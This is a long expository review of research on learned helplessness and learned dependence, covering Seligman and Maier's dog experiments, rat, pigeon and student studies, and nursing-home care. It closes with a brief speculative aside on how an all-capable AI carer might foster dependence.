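# Learned helplessness and learned dependence, from animal experiments and nursing homes to care by AI

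## Control, reward and dependence: the ideas behind the research

Learned helplessness is the failure of an animal or person to act to improve its situation after experiencing events it could not control. The psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier developed the idea in the 1960s from experiments on dogs at the University of Pennsylvania. Learned dependency is dependent behaviour that a person keeps up because it reliably brings attention and help. The psychologist Margret Baltes developed this idea by watching staff and residents in nursing homes. Both ideas concern people or animals that don't do something they are able to do for themselves.

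A dog is placed in a box divided by a barrier no higher than its shoulder. When a shock comes through the floor, the dog can stop it by jumping the barrier. A dog normally learns this within a few trials. But a dog that spent part of the previous day in a hammock, receiving shocks it could not stop, runs about for half a minute, then lies down and whines until the shock ends by itself. Such dogs are strong enough to jump, as Maier and Seligman note in *Learned Helplessness* (1976), because they occasionally cross the barrier between shocks.

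A care-home resident who can wash herself, slowly, may still sit on the edge of her bed until someone comes to wash her. Her carers have reasons to do so. *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* reports interviews with nursing assistants in Hunan Province, China. One explained that staff can bathe a resident very quickly, while a resident who bathes herself takes far more of their time and energy. Another, responsible for six people, could offer walking practice once a week at most.

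The dog and the resident behave alike, but the causes may be different. The dog has been through pain that it could not stop. The resident may never have been harmed, and she may be waiting because that brings her warm water and a friendly assistant.

### Contingency and control

Psychologists measure how much an action matters by its contingency, which is the chance of an outcome if one acts minus its chance if one does not:

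contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

O'Callaghan, Vaghi and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, write this difference as ΔP, which runs from −1 to 1. A creature has control over an outcome when at least one action open to it has a contingency other than zero, and the outcome is uncontrollable only if the contingency is zero for every available action. Maier and Seligman say more plainly that control exists whenever the subject can change what it gets by doing something or refraining from it. A dog that finds barking useless still has control if jumping works.

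In an invented example, a woman who lives alone gets breakfast on 90 per cent of the mornings when she tries to make it (sometimes the bread has run out) and on 10 per cent of the mornings when she does not (a neighbour sometimes brings it). A carer then starts to bring breakfast every morning, whether or not she tries to make it. The table adds two variations, also invented.

| Situation | P(breakfast) if she makes it | P(breakfast) if she does not | Contingency |
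|---|---|---|---|
| She lives alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A carer provides breakfast in every case | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| There is no food and nobody calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A carer steps in only if she has not tried | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

When the carer is always there, the woman eats more reliably than she ever did, but her own efforts no longer affect whether she eats. The contingency is zero, as it would be in an empty house. Contingency alone therefore doesn't show whether she has plenty or nothing, and only experiments can settle whether people and animals respond to the two situations in the same way. The last row shows a negative contingency, where trying slightly lowers her chance of being fed. By the definition she still has control there, because she can raise that chance by not trying.

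According to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023), the behaviourist psychology dominant in 1967 needed only one of the two probabilities, the chance of the outcome given the act. On that view, a behaviour grows stronger whenever a reward closely follows it. The woman's habit of cooking should therefore strengthen when the carer arrives, because the chance of breakfast after cooking rises from 0.9 to 1. If she is sensitive to both probabilities, the habit should weaken.

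A recent experiment comes close to testing this. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had 50 students press keys for points. During training, a press earned a reward with probability 0.6 and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, a press still earned a reward with probability 0.6, but not pressing now earned one with probability 0.9. Pressing fell from about 0.9 times a second to under 0.4, and it fell just as far for a key that the students had practised four times as much. In a second experiment pressing fell less, to about 0.6 times a second. People evidently notice what happens when they do nothing, at least when money or points depend on it.

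The students faced a negative contingency, whereas the carer's breakfast is a case of zero contingency. *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* describes a closer parallel in mice. Mice trained to press a lever for food began to receive it at random instead, every 80 seconds on average, whether or not they pressed. After eight days they pressed much less, but they still wanted the food and visited the tray as often as before.

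Contingency is a fact about a person's surroundings, and she can be wrong about it or respond to it without being able to report it. O'Callaghan and colleagues let people press a space bar, or not, for rewards of 25 pence, and after each minute asked how far pressing had caused or prevented the money. Healthy volunteers aged 52 to 71 pressed less in the blocks where money came only when they held back, but their ratings did not follow the change. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but the result is a reason to be cautious about interviews, because an older person may have adjusted to a carer's habits without being able to say so.

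How much control a person has also depends on the action and outcome in question. Suppose the carer cooks whatever the woman asks for. Her own cooking now has a contingency of zero for whether she eats, but her asking has a high contingency for what she eats. She has lost control through cooking and kept, or perhaps gained, control through asking. Both count equally as control under the definition, but it can't be used to determine whether successfully asking for things keeps a person as active as successfully doing them.

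### Reinforcement, extinction and punishment

A consequence reinforces a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely to recur. The consequence may be that something pleasant arrives or that something unpleasant stops, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) counts escape from an aversive event as negative reinforcement. For example, the ordinary dog jumps the barrier again because jumping ended the shock. People can reinforce a behaviour without intending to. A carer who talks to a resident only while washing her may reinforce her waiting to be washed, even if he would be glad for her to wash herself.

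Extinction is the fading of a behaviour that no longer brings its reinforcer, but it does not erase the behaviour. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe how an extinguished behaviour can return after a break, or when a newer behaviour that earned rewards in its place stops earning them. If the second effect also occurs in care homes, which are very different from the laboratory, a resident who gave up washing because nobody took any notice might start again if waiting no longer brought help.

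Punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it less likely, either by bringing something unpleasant or by taking away something good. Taking something away is easy to confuse with extinction. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the loss depends on the behaviour. If the carer breaks off a conversation whenever the resident picks up the flannel, and she then stops picking it up, he has punished washing. If praise for washing has stopped, and would not have come whatever she did, the process is extinction. By the same test, shocks that arrive regardless of behaviour are not punishment, so the dog in the hammock could not learn from them which actions to avoid.

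### What a yoked design isolates

A dog that lies still after 64 shocks might be injured, exhausted or frightened. To show that the lack of control made it passive, an experimenter has to compare it with a dog that received the same shocks but could stop them. A yoked design provides this comparison. One animal can end each shock with a response such as pressing a panel with its nose. The apparatus ends its partner's shock at the same instant, whatever the partner is doing. Both receive shocks of the same number, length and timing, so a later difference between the two groups has to come from control. Researchers usually add a third group that gets no shocks. Seligman and Maier first used this arrangement in 1967, and the dogs without control were the ones that later failed to cross the barrier.

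Without a partner that can stop the same shocks, a researcher can easily mistake effects of the shock for effects of lacking control. After inescapable shock, rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less in their wheels. But Baratta and colleagues point out that rats able to stop the same shocks show the same losses, so those changes come from the shock itself.

Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, used a variant in which each of eight mice served as its own partner. Pressing either of two levers earned food, but every eighth press of one lever also gave a shock to the feet. The experimenters recorded when these shocks occurred, then replayed the same number with the same timing while the mouse had access to the other lever, regardless of what it pressed. The mice cut back only on the lever that caused shocks and showed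 no loss of preference for the other. The sample was small, but the difference was large and grew over three days.

Yoking shows that control makes a difference, but not which of the two groups has been changed by learning. In the dog experiments, the animals with control later behaved like animals that had never been shocked. This result fits two accounts. One is that the dogs with control were largely unchanged and the helpless dogs had learned something. The other is that prolonged shock makes any animal passive, and learning that it has control cancels the effect. Baratta and colleagues, two of whom had proposed the original theory, now hold the second account.

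### Four routes to inactivity

With these terms it is possible to separate four ways in which a capable person might stop acting for herself.

In the dog experiments, helplessness follows repeated harm that the animal can do nothing to change. Its distinctive sign is that the animal later hardly tries to act, even to end its own pain, in a new place where action would work. Both versions of the theory predict this passivity, but they disagree about whether it is learned.

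Good things can also arrive no matter what a person does, as the carer's breakfast did. Real care often comes close to this. In *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) made 1,815 structured observations of morning care, including breakfast, on eight Dutch wards, and found staff taking over tasks regardless of what each resident could do. A person who stops making breakfast under such conditions is only saving effort. The worry is that she may also become slower to act, or to learn that acting works, when something else is at stake. Baratta and colleagues recall that Seligman and Maier originally expected this, predicting that "inescapable food" would interfere with later learning much as inescapable shock does.

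Rewards for dependence work differently, because the contingency is not zero. In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980) observed morning care and found that staff almost always responded to dependent behaviour with help and most often did not respond to independent behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a carer stays to talk on 90 per cent of the mornings when a resident waits to be washed and on 20 per cent of those when she washes herself. She will be clean either way, but the contingency between waiting and company is 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7. She is close to the opposite of a helpless dog, because she has control over how much company she gets, and she gets more by not washing herself.

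People can lose a skill through disuse without learning anything about consequences. A staff member interviewed for *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes* said "if you don't use it, you lose it", which is a rule of thumb and not evidence. A resident who walks only once a week gets weaker and in time can't walk to the washbasin, even if she wants to and knows what going there would achieve. The other routes can also lead to disuse, since a person who stops acting for any reason stops practising.

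All four may be at work in one person. One can tell them apart by changing something and seeing how she responds, but not just by watching her sit. If she washes herself as soon as the carer offers to stay and chat, she was waiting for the company. If she washes only when the carer is away, she had been leaving the job to someone who would do it anyway. If she tries and cannot, the problem is in her muscles or her memory of how to wash. If she does not try even when she is cold and uncomfortable and nobody is coming, learned helplessness like that of the dog in the experiments becomes a serious possibility.

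The experiments on each route vary widely in quality and need examining in turn. They also bear on a hypothetical extreme of good care, an all-capable AI that could meet every need of a person better than the person could. Its effect on the people in its care would depend on which route that care resembled. If it prevented harm, they would have little occasion to learn what the dog learned. It might still supply everything unasked, or respond more warmly to need than to competence, and these two designs have different predicted effects. Under either design, people would risk losing abilities through disuse unless they kept doing things they no longer had to do.

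## Animals and students who could not control harm, 1965–1978

The helplessness experiments grew out of a theory of how animals learn to avoid danger, which Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania was testing in the mid-1960s. A dog that jumps a barrier when a warning light comes on never feels the shock, so it is hard to say what rewards the jump. Solomon proposed that the reward is relief from fear. The light frightens the dog because it has come before shocks, and jumping turns the light off. If that is right, any signal that frightens a dog should make it jump, even one it has never encountered in the box with the barrier.

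Two graduate students, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, tried to check this by pairing a signal with shocks the dogs could not stop and then teaching the dogs to jump. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz, in *From Helplessness to Hope*, recall that the dogs often failed to learn, and that many did not jump even to end a shock that had already started. The laboratory avoided the problem by teaching the jump first. Seligman and Maier, also graduate students, thought the failure to learn deserved its own study.

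In *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) gave the shocks without the signal. Eight dogs received 64 five-second shocks in a hammock. A day later, each had ten trials in the two-sided box. The lights dimmed ten seconds before each shock, so a dog that jumped in time could avoid it. These dogs failed to escape on 68 of their 80 trials, compared with 16 of 80 for eight dogs with no earlier shock. Shorter shocks had a weaker effect. Dogs given 640 half-second shocks failed 55 times, and dogs given 64 half-second shocks failed 42 times.

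To test whether the dogs had simply got used to shock, Overmier and Seligman raised the current in the box by over 40 per cent for another eight dogs, which still failed 54 times. The dogs might also have learned to dull the pain by tensing their muscles in the hammock, and gone on doing so in the box instead of jumping. To test this, the experimenters paralysed eight dogs with curare and kept them breathing artificially during the shocks, so that they couldn't practise any movement. These dogs later failed 47 times, while dogs that had been paralysed without shocks failed only 13 times. Overmier and Seligman suggested that the dogs had learned to be helpless, and proposed an experiment that varied how much control a dog had.

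### Dogs whose panel worked and dogs whose panel did not

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) carried out that experiment with three groups of eight dogs. The escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel on either side of the head; otherwise it stopped after 30 seconds. These dogs learned to press quickly over 64 shocks. The panels did nothing for the yoked dogs, which typically stopped pressing them after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks in the hammock.

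In this first version of the yoked design, each shock to a yoked dog lasted as long as the escape dogs' average for that trial, for a total of 226 seconds. Because the yoked dogs were matched to the group rather than to single partners, a yoked dog may have received more or less shock than a particular escape dog, although the groups were equal on average. All 24 dogs went into the box a day later.

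| Group | Mean time to cross, in seconds (60 at most) | Mean failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock in hammock | 25.9 | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Maier and Seligman later wrote that the six yoked dogs had "failed completely", which slightly overstates the result. When the experimenters put these six back in the box a week later, five failed all ten further trials.

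The groups were small, with eight dogs each, and Seligman and Maier discarded two other dogs from the escape group because they never learned to press the panel. Dogs that learned slowly in the hammock might also learn slowly in the box, so removing them could have made the escape group's results look better. One of the two escaped normally when tested after 48 hours, but shocked dogs have usually recovered by then. The other was too ill to test. Even if both had stayed in and failed, the escape group would have had two failures among ten dogs, against six among eight in the group that could not stop the shocks, a difference too large for the discarded dogs to explain.

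Seligman and Maier then tested whether having controlled shock would protect a dog from the effects of later inescapable shock, an effect they called immunization. Nine dogs had ten ordinary trials in the box, then a day of inescapable shock in the hammock, then 30 more trials in the box. Over the 40 trials, they did as well as nine dogs that had lain in the hammock without shocks. Nine dogs that had no training before the inescapable shock failed far more often. On the first day, another nine dogs received shocks in the box that ended regardless of what they did. These dogs were not protected, so earlier exposure to shock in the box was not enough by itself.

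However, the protected dogs had already practised the jump that the test required. Maier and Seligman accepted that this practice, rather than the experience of control, could explain why the dogs still jumped. Practice explains less well why they pressed the useless panels in the hammock more than untrained dogs did, since nobody had taught them to press panels. They seem to have carried over something more general, perhaps an expectation that some action would work.

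### A hundred helpless dogs, and four that recovered

Between 1965 and 1969 the experimenters gave inescapable shock to about 150 dogs. Maier and Seligman report that about two thirds became helpless and the rest behaved normally, with nothing in between. About 5 per cent of several hundred dogs with no earlier shock in the laboratory also failed to learn. The theory has to explain both the shocked dogs that resisted helplessness and the unshocked dogs that failed. Maier and Seligman could only suggest that the difference lay in the dogs' experiences before they arrived, which were unknown because the dogs were mongrels of unknown history. In a later experiment that supports this guess, dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little chance to control anything, became lastingly helpless after small amounts of inescapable shock.

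If a helpless dog expects that nothing works, showing it that something works should cure it. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, tried this on four dogs from the yoked group. All four had failed to escape the shock on every trial in the box, and they failed again a week later. The experimenters first took out the barrier, leaving a ledge five inches high, opened a window on the safe side and called "Here, boy" during the shocks. One dog began to cross reliably after 20 such trials, but the other three lay still.

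The experimenters tied two long leashes around the neck of each of these three dogs and dragged it to the safe side each time, so that the shock or warning signal stopped as the dog crossed. The dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 drags before they began to move on their own. The experimenters then raised the barrier step by step to shoulder height, and all four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every remaining trial, including trials held five to ten days later.

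The result is striking, but it comes from very few animals. The experiment had no comparison group of equally helpless dogs that went untreated, though the failures had already lasted at least a week and a half when treatment began. Dragging the dogs across also gave them practice at crossing, so their recovery can't show that an expectation changed. Calling the dogs and giving them an open path was not enough for most of them.

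### The original theory, step by step

Learning theorists of the time thought an animal could learn that an outcome follows an act, or that it no longer does. Seligman and Maier added that an animal could learn that the outcome is independent of the act.

A dog in the hammock turns its head, and the shock happens to stop. It turns its head during the next shock and nothing changes, and another shock stops while the dog is lying still. Over dozens of shocks, the chance of relief is the same whether or not the dog turns its head, barks, pulls or does anything else, so the contingency between each action and relief is zero.

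According to Maier and Seligman, the dog learns that nothing it does affects the shock, and it expects this to hold for later shocks, even in a different place. It then tries less, because animals try partly because they expect trying to bring relief. If it does happen to jump the barrier, it has trouble learning that the jump ended the shock, since so many earlier shocks ended by coincidence after something it did. A dog that has not had inescapable shock may sit through the first few shocks, but once it jumps successfully it goes on jumping. About a third of the dogs that had received inescapable shock also jumped successfully after three or four failures, but then went back to taking the shock.

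Seligman later added an emotional effect. Trauma causes fear, which lasts until the animal finds out whether it has control. If it finds that it has none, depression replaces the fear.

In Maier and Seligman's theory, helplessness depends on what the animal expects, even if that expectation is wrong. They illustrate this with an experiment by the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer, who had students listen to a loud mixture of Spanish and Armenian speech and office-machine noise. Some students had a button and were told that it would stop the noise, but that the experimenter would prefer they not press it. None of them pressed it, yet on later tasks they did as well as students who had really been able to turn the noise off.

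An expectation this general should also affect behaviour unrelated to escaping shock, and several experiments suggested that it did. Mice that had been unable to stop a shock were later the slowest to swim out of a flooded alley. Rats that had learned to run to a box for food, and then found it empty, normally jumped out when they could, but rats that had earlier received inescapable shocks stayed in the box. The theory also applied to good events, which led to the prediction about free food. Maier and Seligman warned that many of these experiments allowed other explanations and that the spread of helplessness must have limits, which nobody had yet found.

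### Why rats needed a harder task

Rats did not fit the theory at first. After inescapable shock, they were usually a little slow on the first few trials and then learned as well as other rats. This seems to be because rats run automatically when shocked, so they don't need to expect running to help and have almost nothing to learn. In experiments that Maier published with two colleagues in 1973, rats crossed the box in an average of 2.67 seconds on the first trial and were no faster after 30 trials. Untreated dogs took about 30 seconds of shock to first cross the barrier.

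The same researchers therefore made the rats cross the box and come back before the shock would stop. Half of the rats that had earlier received inescapable shock never learned to do this, while every rat in the comparison groups did. Levers gave a similar result. All the groups had no trouble pressing once to end a shock, but when it took three presses, the rats that had received inescapable shock did badly.

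Two crossings are more tiring than one and mean more time under shock, so weak or frozen muscles could still have explained the result. Maier and his colleague Testa separated effort from learning in two experiments. In one, the rats had to cross twice, but the shock paused for a second after the first crossing. This made the connection between running and relief easier to notice without reducing the work, and the previously shocked rats now learned as well as unshocked ones. In the other, the rats had to cross only once, but the shock continued briefly afterwards. A one-second delay badly slowed the rats that had received inescapable shock and had no effect on the others.

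Maier and Testa made the effect disappear on a hard task and appear on an easy one by changing only how plainly the action was connected to its result. This lessens the suspicion raised when researchers keep changing the task until an effect appears. The result is good evidence for the part of the theory about slow learning, but weaker evidence about the will to try, since these rats were running all along.

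### Rival explanations and the problem of recovery

Critics thought a change in movement could explain the results without appealing to expectations. Bracewell and Black (1974) proposed that restrained animals learn to hold still because struggling makes a shock hurt more. Anisman and Waller (1973) argued that rats freeze when no other response helps. Both ideas can explain why escapable shock does no harm, because an animal that can end the shock has no need to lie still. But neither easily explains the one-second experiments, since a habit of lying still should interfere with running whether or not the shock pauses halfway.

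Jay Weiss proposed that severe uncontrollable shock uses up noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain that animals need to move. Weiss had found that yoked rats developed more stomach ulcers and lost more weight than rats that could control the same shocks, so it was reasonable to think that lack of control did more physical damage. This account was harder to answer because animals did move less after uncontrollable shock, as both it and learned helplessness predicted, and almost every test of learning required them to move.

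Researchers answered the critics by finding tests in which moving did not help. Maier and colleagues describe one from 1980 in which learning was unrelated to how much an animal moved, and one from 1984 in which animals had to hold back an active response to end the shock. In the 1984 test, animals that had earlier received uncontrollable shock kept making the response and so failed to escape. A shortage of the noradrenaline needed for movement can't explain this failure, because the animals were too active. Maier and colleagues do not reject the critics' claim about movement, since uncontrollable shock often reduced movement as well as impairing learning.

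A more awkward problem for the original theory was visible from the start. The effect mostly disappeared within two days, which is odd if the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Overmier and Seligman tested separate groups of eight dogs after different delays. The dogs tested 24 hours after inescapable shock failed on 57 of 80 trials, but those tested after 48 hours failed on only 18, after 72 hours on 23, and after 144 hours on 19. The groups tested after 48 hours or more hardly differed from dogs that had never been shocked.

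The helplessness did not always fade within two days. Of the six yoked dogs that failed in the box within the first day, five were still helpless a week later. Several sessions in the hammock also made the effect last. Seligman and Maier suggested that learning caused the helplessness and that temporary emotional exhaustion determined how long it lasted. But a chemical shortage that the body corrects within two days would explain the recovery at least as well.

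Reports differ on how long the effect lasts in rats. Maier and Seligman wrote in 1976 that rats did equally badly at escaping after five minutes, an hour, a day and a week. Baratta, Maier, Seligman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the interference with escape lasts only two or three days, and listed this among the facts the original theory could not easily explain. Brain research had by then led Maier and Seligman to reverse the theory.

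### Students, loud noise and unsolvable problems

In 1971, Thornton and Jacobs found that students given inescapable shocks later sat through shocks they could have stopped. When asked why, 60 per cent said they had no control, so there was no point in trying. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, pointed out that the instructions had described the shocks to these students as unrelated to their responses. Their answers seemed to express the theory, but the students may only have been repeating what they had heard.

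Hiroto told 96 of his own students at the University of Portland that they could do something to stop the noise. A third of them heard 30 bursts of a very loud tone, at 110 decibels, and could end each one with a button. Another third also had a button, but it had no effect, and each burst lasted five seconds. The rest heard nothing at this stage. All the students then used a box with a sliding knob. Moving the knob to one end stopped the tone, and the correct end alternated from trial to trial.

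Students who had been unable to stop the earlier noise failed on more than half of the 18 trials. Those who had been able to stop it failed on 13 per cent, and those who had heard no noise failed on 11 per cent. About 34 per cent of the students exposed to inescapable noise never met Hiroto's standard for having learned, compared with 8 per cent of the others. The students showed the same pattern as the dogs, but to a milder degree.

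Hiroto did not yoke his groups to equalize their exposure to noise. Students with a working button heard an average of only 1.4 seconds per burst, and the helpless group heard more than three times as much. Both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which makes the extra noise a less likely cause of the helplessness but does not rule it out.

He had also chosen students who believed strongly either that they control what happens to them or that luck does. Those who believed in luck were slower to stop the noise with the knob, whatever noise they had heard before. Students who had just been told that the task was a guessing game were also slower. Neither the belief nor the instruction changed how often students failed to stop the noise at all, so both had a weaker effect than the earlier noise.

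Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested whether helplessness would carry over between noise and puzzles. They ran four experiments at once with 96 students, in groups of eight. The noise was a quieter tone, at 90 decibels, and lasted the same length of time for students who could stop it and those who could not. The puzzles showed pairs of patterns that differed in letter, colour, size and border, and students had to work out which feature the experimenter had picked as correct. In the unsolvable version he had picked none, so he said "correct" or "incorrect" according to a fixed list and told the students after each problem that their answer was wrong.

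The later test was either the sliding knob or 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order, so that TRIAD became IARDT. Anyone who noticed the pattern could solve the rest almost at once. Inescapable noise made students worse at stopping noise with the knob and generally worse at anagrams. Unsolvable puzzles also made them worse with the knob, but had no significant effect on anagrams. When Hiroto and Seligman repeated the anagram experiment on 24 new students, with four puzzles instead of three, the students given unsolvable puzzles did worse.

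Hiroto and Seligman thought that muscle habits could not explain helplessness that carried over from noise to puzzles and from puzzles to noise, and it is hard to see what posture could stop someone from solving an anagram. The size of the effect is less certain. The groups were very small, and the one experiment that failed was repeated with a stronger treatment. Hiroto and Seligman also replaced six students who could not solve the solvable puzzles, which left abler students in the group that was expected to do well. All the students thought the two tasks were parts of one experiment, so the results don't show whether the effect would carry over outside it.

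A similar study by Miller and Seligman illustrates the slow learning that the theory predicts. Students who were not depressed needed an average of 6.9 correct anagrams in a row to see the pattern after inescapable noise, compared with 4.5 after escapable noise and 3.7 after no noise.

### The 1978 reformulation

Hiroto and Seligman had asked their students whether they themselves had been unable to solve the problem and whether it was impossible to solve. Those in the helpless groups tended to agree with both. The theory did not distinguish between these beliefs, but a person who thinks a puzzle is impossible is in a different position from one who thinks she is too stupid for it, even though neither expects to succeed.

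The original theory did not explain why the same lack of control sometimes made people try less and sometimes made them do better. Roth and Kubal (1975) had students fail at a task and then go to what they believed was an unrelated experiment in the same building. Students who had heard that the first task predicted college grades did badly in the second experiment, while those who had heard that it was just a study of learning did better. Tennen and Eller (1977) gave students unsolvable problems and described them as getting either easier or harder. Failure at the "easy" problems hurt students' later work on anagrams, while failure at the "hard" ones improved it. Some studies found no harm at all.

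Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that a person who finds she has no control asks why, and that the effects depend on her answer. They called it personal helplessness when she thinks others could succeed where she can't, as with a student who studies endlessly and still fails exams that his classmates pass. They called it universal helplessness when she thinks nobody could succeed, as with a father whose child has incurable leukaemia. Both the student and the father may stop trying, but only the student has reason to think less of himself.

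The cause a person settles on can also be lasting or temporary, and broad or narrow. One example is a student who has just done badly on the math part of an entrance exam and faces the verbal part in an hour.

| What the student blames | Examples | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Herself or something outside her | Lack of ability, or unfair tests | Whether her self-esteem falls |
| Something lasting or something passing | Lack of ability, or exhaustion | Whether she is still helpless when she retakes the exam months later |
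| Something broad or something narrow | Lack of intelligence, or lack of mathematical ability | Whether she also gives up on the verbal test |

In the 1976 account, lack of control led to the expectation, which then affected behaviour. Abramson and colleagues added the person's explanation for the lack of control as a step before the expectation. They also separated passivity from sadness. Someone who gets $1,000 a month from a trust fund whatever she does may grow passive about money, but she isn't depressed by it, so they concluded that sadness comes from expecting bad things rather than from lacking control as such.

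The new theory can explain Roth and Kubal's results, because students are more likely to blame something broad ("I'm stupid") for failing a test that predicts grades than for failing in a mere study of learning. But Abramson and colleagues admitted that they were explaining these results after the fact, and that hardly anyone had recorded what the students blamed. They also couldn't explain well why some people improved, though they suggested that people may try to reassert control once they leave the place where they lacked it.

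Experiments that tried to change people's explanations gave partial support. The psychologist Carol Dweck found that students told to put failures in mathematics down to lack of effort did better afterwards than those who put them down to lack of ability. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) reports that depressed students did much better at anagrams when they blamed their failure at earlier, unsolvable problems on the problems' difficulty rather than their own incompetence. Abramson and colleagues say that in the same experiment, students who were not depressed did badly whichever they blamed. That result fits the claim that personal and universal helplessness both reduce effort, but the improvement among depressed students needs another explanation, such as a change in how broad they thought the cause was.

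In another experiment, *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, people who received feedback unrelated to their answers became more anxious, depressed and hostile. But they did no worse than anyone else on the next task, with or without a delay in between. The 1978 theory can explain this if they blamed something specific to the first task. It could also have explained worse performance if they had blamed themselves, so such an experiment can test the theory only if researchers find out what people blame before seeing how they perform.

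## When good things arrive whatever one does, 1963–2026

If animals become passive because they learn that nothing they do matters, pain should not be necessary. A rat that receives food at random should learn the same thing as a rat that receives shocks at random. Seligman and Maier predicted this because, as Baratta and colleagues recall, they saw helplessness purely as learning and gave no weight to the stress of shock.

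Free food is much more like benevolent care than shock is, because a good carer hurts nobody and gives people what they need whether or not they try. The dog experiments apply directly to such care if lack of control over anything at all is enough to make an animal passive, but they have little to do with it if pain is also necessary.

The experiments tested whether animals that had been given free food were slower to learn after it stopped, when they had to earn their food or escape danger.

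### Pigeons and "learned laziness"

In an early test published in 1972, Engberg, Hansen, Welker and Thomas trained one group of pigeons to press a treadle for food. A second group got food regardless of what it did, and a third learned only to eat from the food hopper. All the pigeons then underwent autoshaping, a procedure in which a disc lights up briefly and food follows whether or not the bird pecks the disc. Pigeons usually start pecking it anyway. Maier and Seligman report that the treadle-trained birds were the quickest to start and the birds that had been fed regardless of what they did were the slowest. Engberg and colleagues suggested the name "learned laziness".

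Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz raised two objections the next year. First, pecking does not produce the food in autoshaping, so slowness to peck is not a failure to learn that an action works. Second, the birds with free food had probably got used to standing by the hopper, which would keep them away from the disc. The treadle-trained birds had a competing habit too, but the experimenters removed the treadle before the test and left the hopper in place.

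Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974), in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking*, checked this by leaving the treadle in place for some of the trained birds. The pigeons' earlier experience made very little difference to how fast they learned to peck. Once pecking had settled down, the trained birds that still had a treadle pecked less than the trained birds without one, and so did the birds that had been given free food. Trained pigeons therefore looked as "lazy" as pigeons given free food, provided they had something else to do.

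Welker, who had worked on the first experiment, then designed a better test. Pressing a treadle was now the only way to get grain, and the birds that had earlier earned grain by pecking a key still had the key in front of them. *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons* (Welker, 1976) reports that long experience of free grain slowed the birds' learning, especially when the rule for getting grain was more complex, such as three presses instead of one. Inescapable shock had affected rats in the same way. But the birds with free grain may still have had the strongest habit of waiting at the hopper. According to a short review in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test* (Job, 1987), the effect also lasted only a few trials. This is much milder than the helplessness of dogs that lay down and took the shock.

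### Rats and mice

Job's own experiment used 40 hungry rats in four groups. Over eight days, three of the groups received 980 food pellets each in a box with a bar. The rats then had to learn to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze, which is hard for rats because the correct turn changes on every trial. A second experimenter changed the marks on the rats before the maze trials, so Job did not know which group he was testing.

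| How the rats got their pellets | Mean trials needed to learn the maze |
|---|---|
| By pressing the bar, one pellet per press | 41.2 |
| Whenever a partner pressed its bar (yoked) | 65.2 |
| All at once, in the cup at the start of each session | 58.6 |
| No pellets in the box, but extra food in the home cage | 52.9 |

The yoked rats learned more slowly than both the rats that had earned their pellets and the rats that had stayed in their home cages. They ran through the maze just as fast, so a habit of sitting still can't explain their mistakes. But they did not learn reliably more slowly than the rats that found a full cup, which had also eaten in the box without doing anything for it. Job suggested that a full cup is also an uncontrollable event, and that these rats had experienced fewer such events. He may be right, but he also counted the daily feeds in the home cage as uncontrollable,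 which would imply that any animal fed by a keeper is somewhat helpless.

Other experiments with rats gave conflicting results. Some found that free food impaired later learning, and some found no effect. A few found an improvement, as Calef and colleagues did in 1984 at one stage of an experiment in which rats ran down a straight alley for food. Job proposes that free food makes rats worse at finding out which action works but doesn't make them slower, so the impairment wouldn't show in a straight alley, where there is nothing to find out. His results fit this explanation, but several of the experiments that found an impairment had no group of animals that earned their food. The impairment in those experiments may therefore have come from the food itself rather than from its arriving whatever the animals did.

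Only a few experiments tested whether receiving food regardless of behaviour weakens an animal's later response to danger. Goodkin reported in 1976 that hungry rats given such food were later slow to learn to escape or avoid shock. In *Generality of US preexposure effects* (Caspy, Frommer and Weiner, 1979), mice had to escape from water. Mice that had earlier received uncontrollable food did worse than mice that had controlled their food and mice that had received none. A habit of waiting at a food hopper does not explain this result well, because there was no hopper in the water. These are the most worrying animal results for anyone planning generous care, but they are old, and because so many experiments with food have conflicted, they need repeating with larger groups.

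### People told they were right whatever they answered

James Benson and Kevin Kennelly (1976) studied whether learned helplessness in people comes from uncontrollable reinforcement or from uncontrollable unpleasant events. Benson had examined the same question in his 1975 thesis. He gave people problems with no solution, and told some that their attempts were always right and others that theirs were always wrong. Constant failure made people worse at a later task, but constant success did not. People who had worked on soluble problems did better afterwards.

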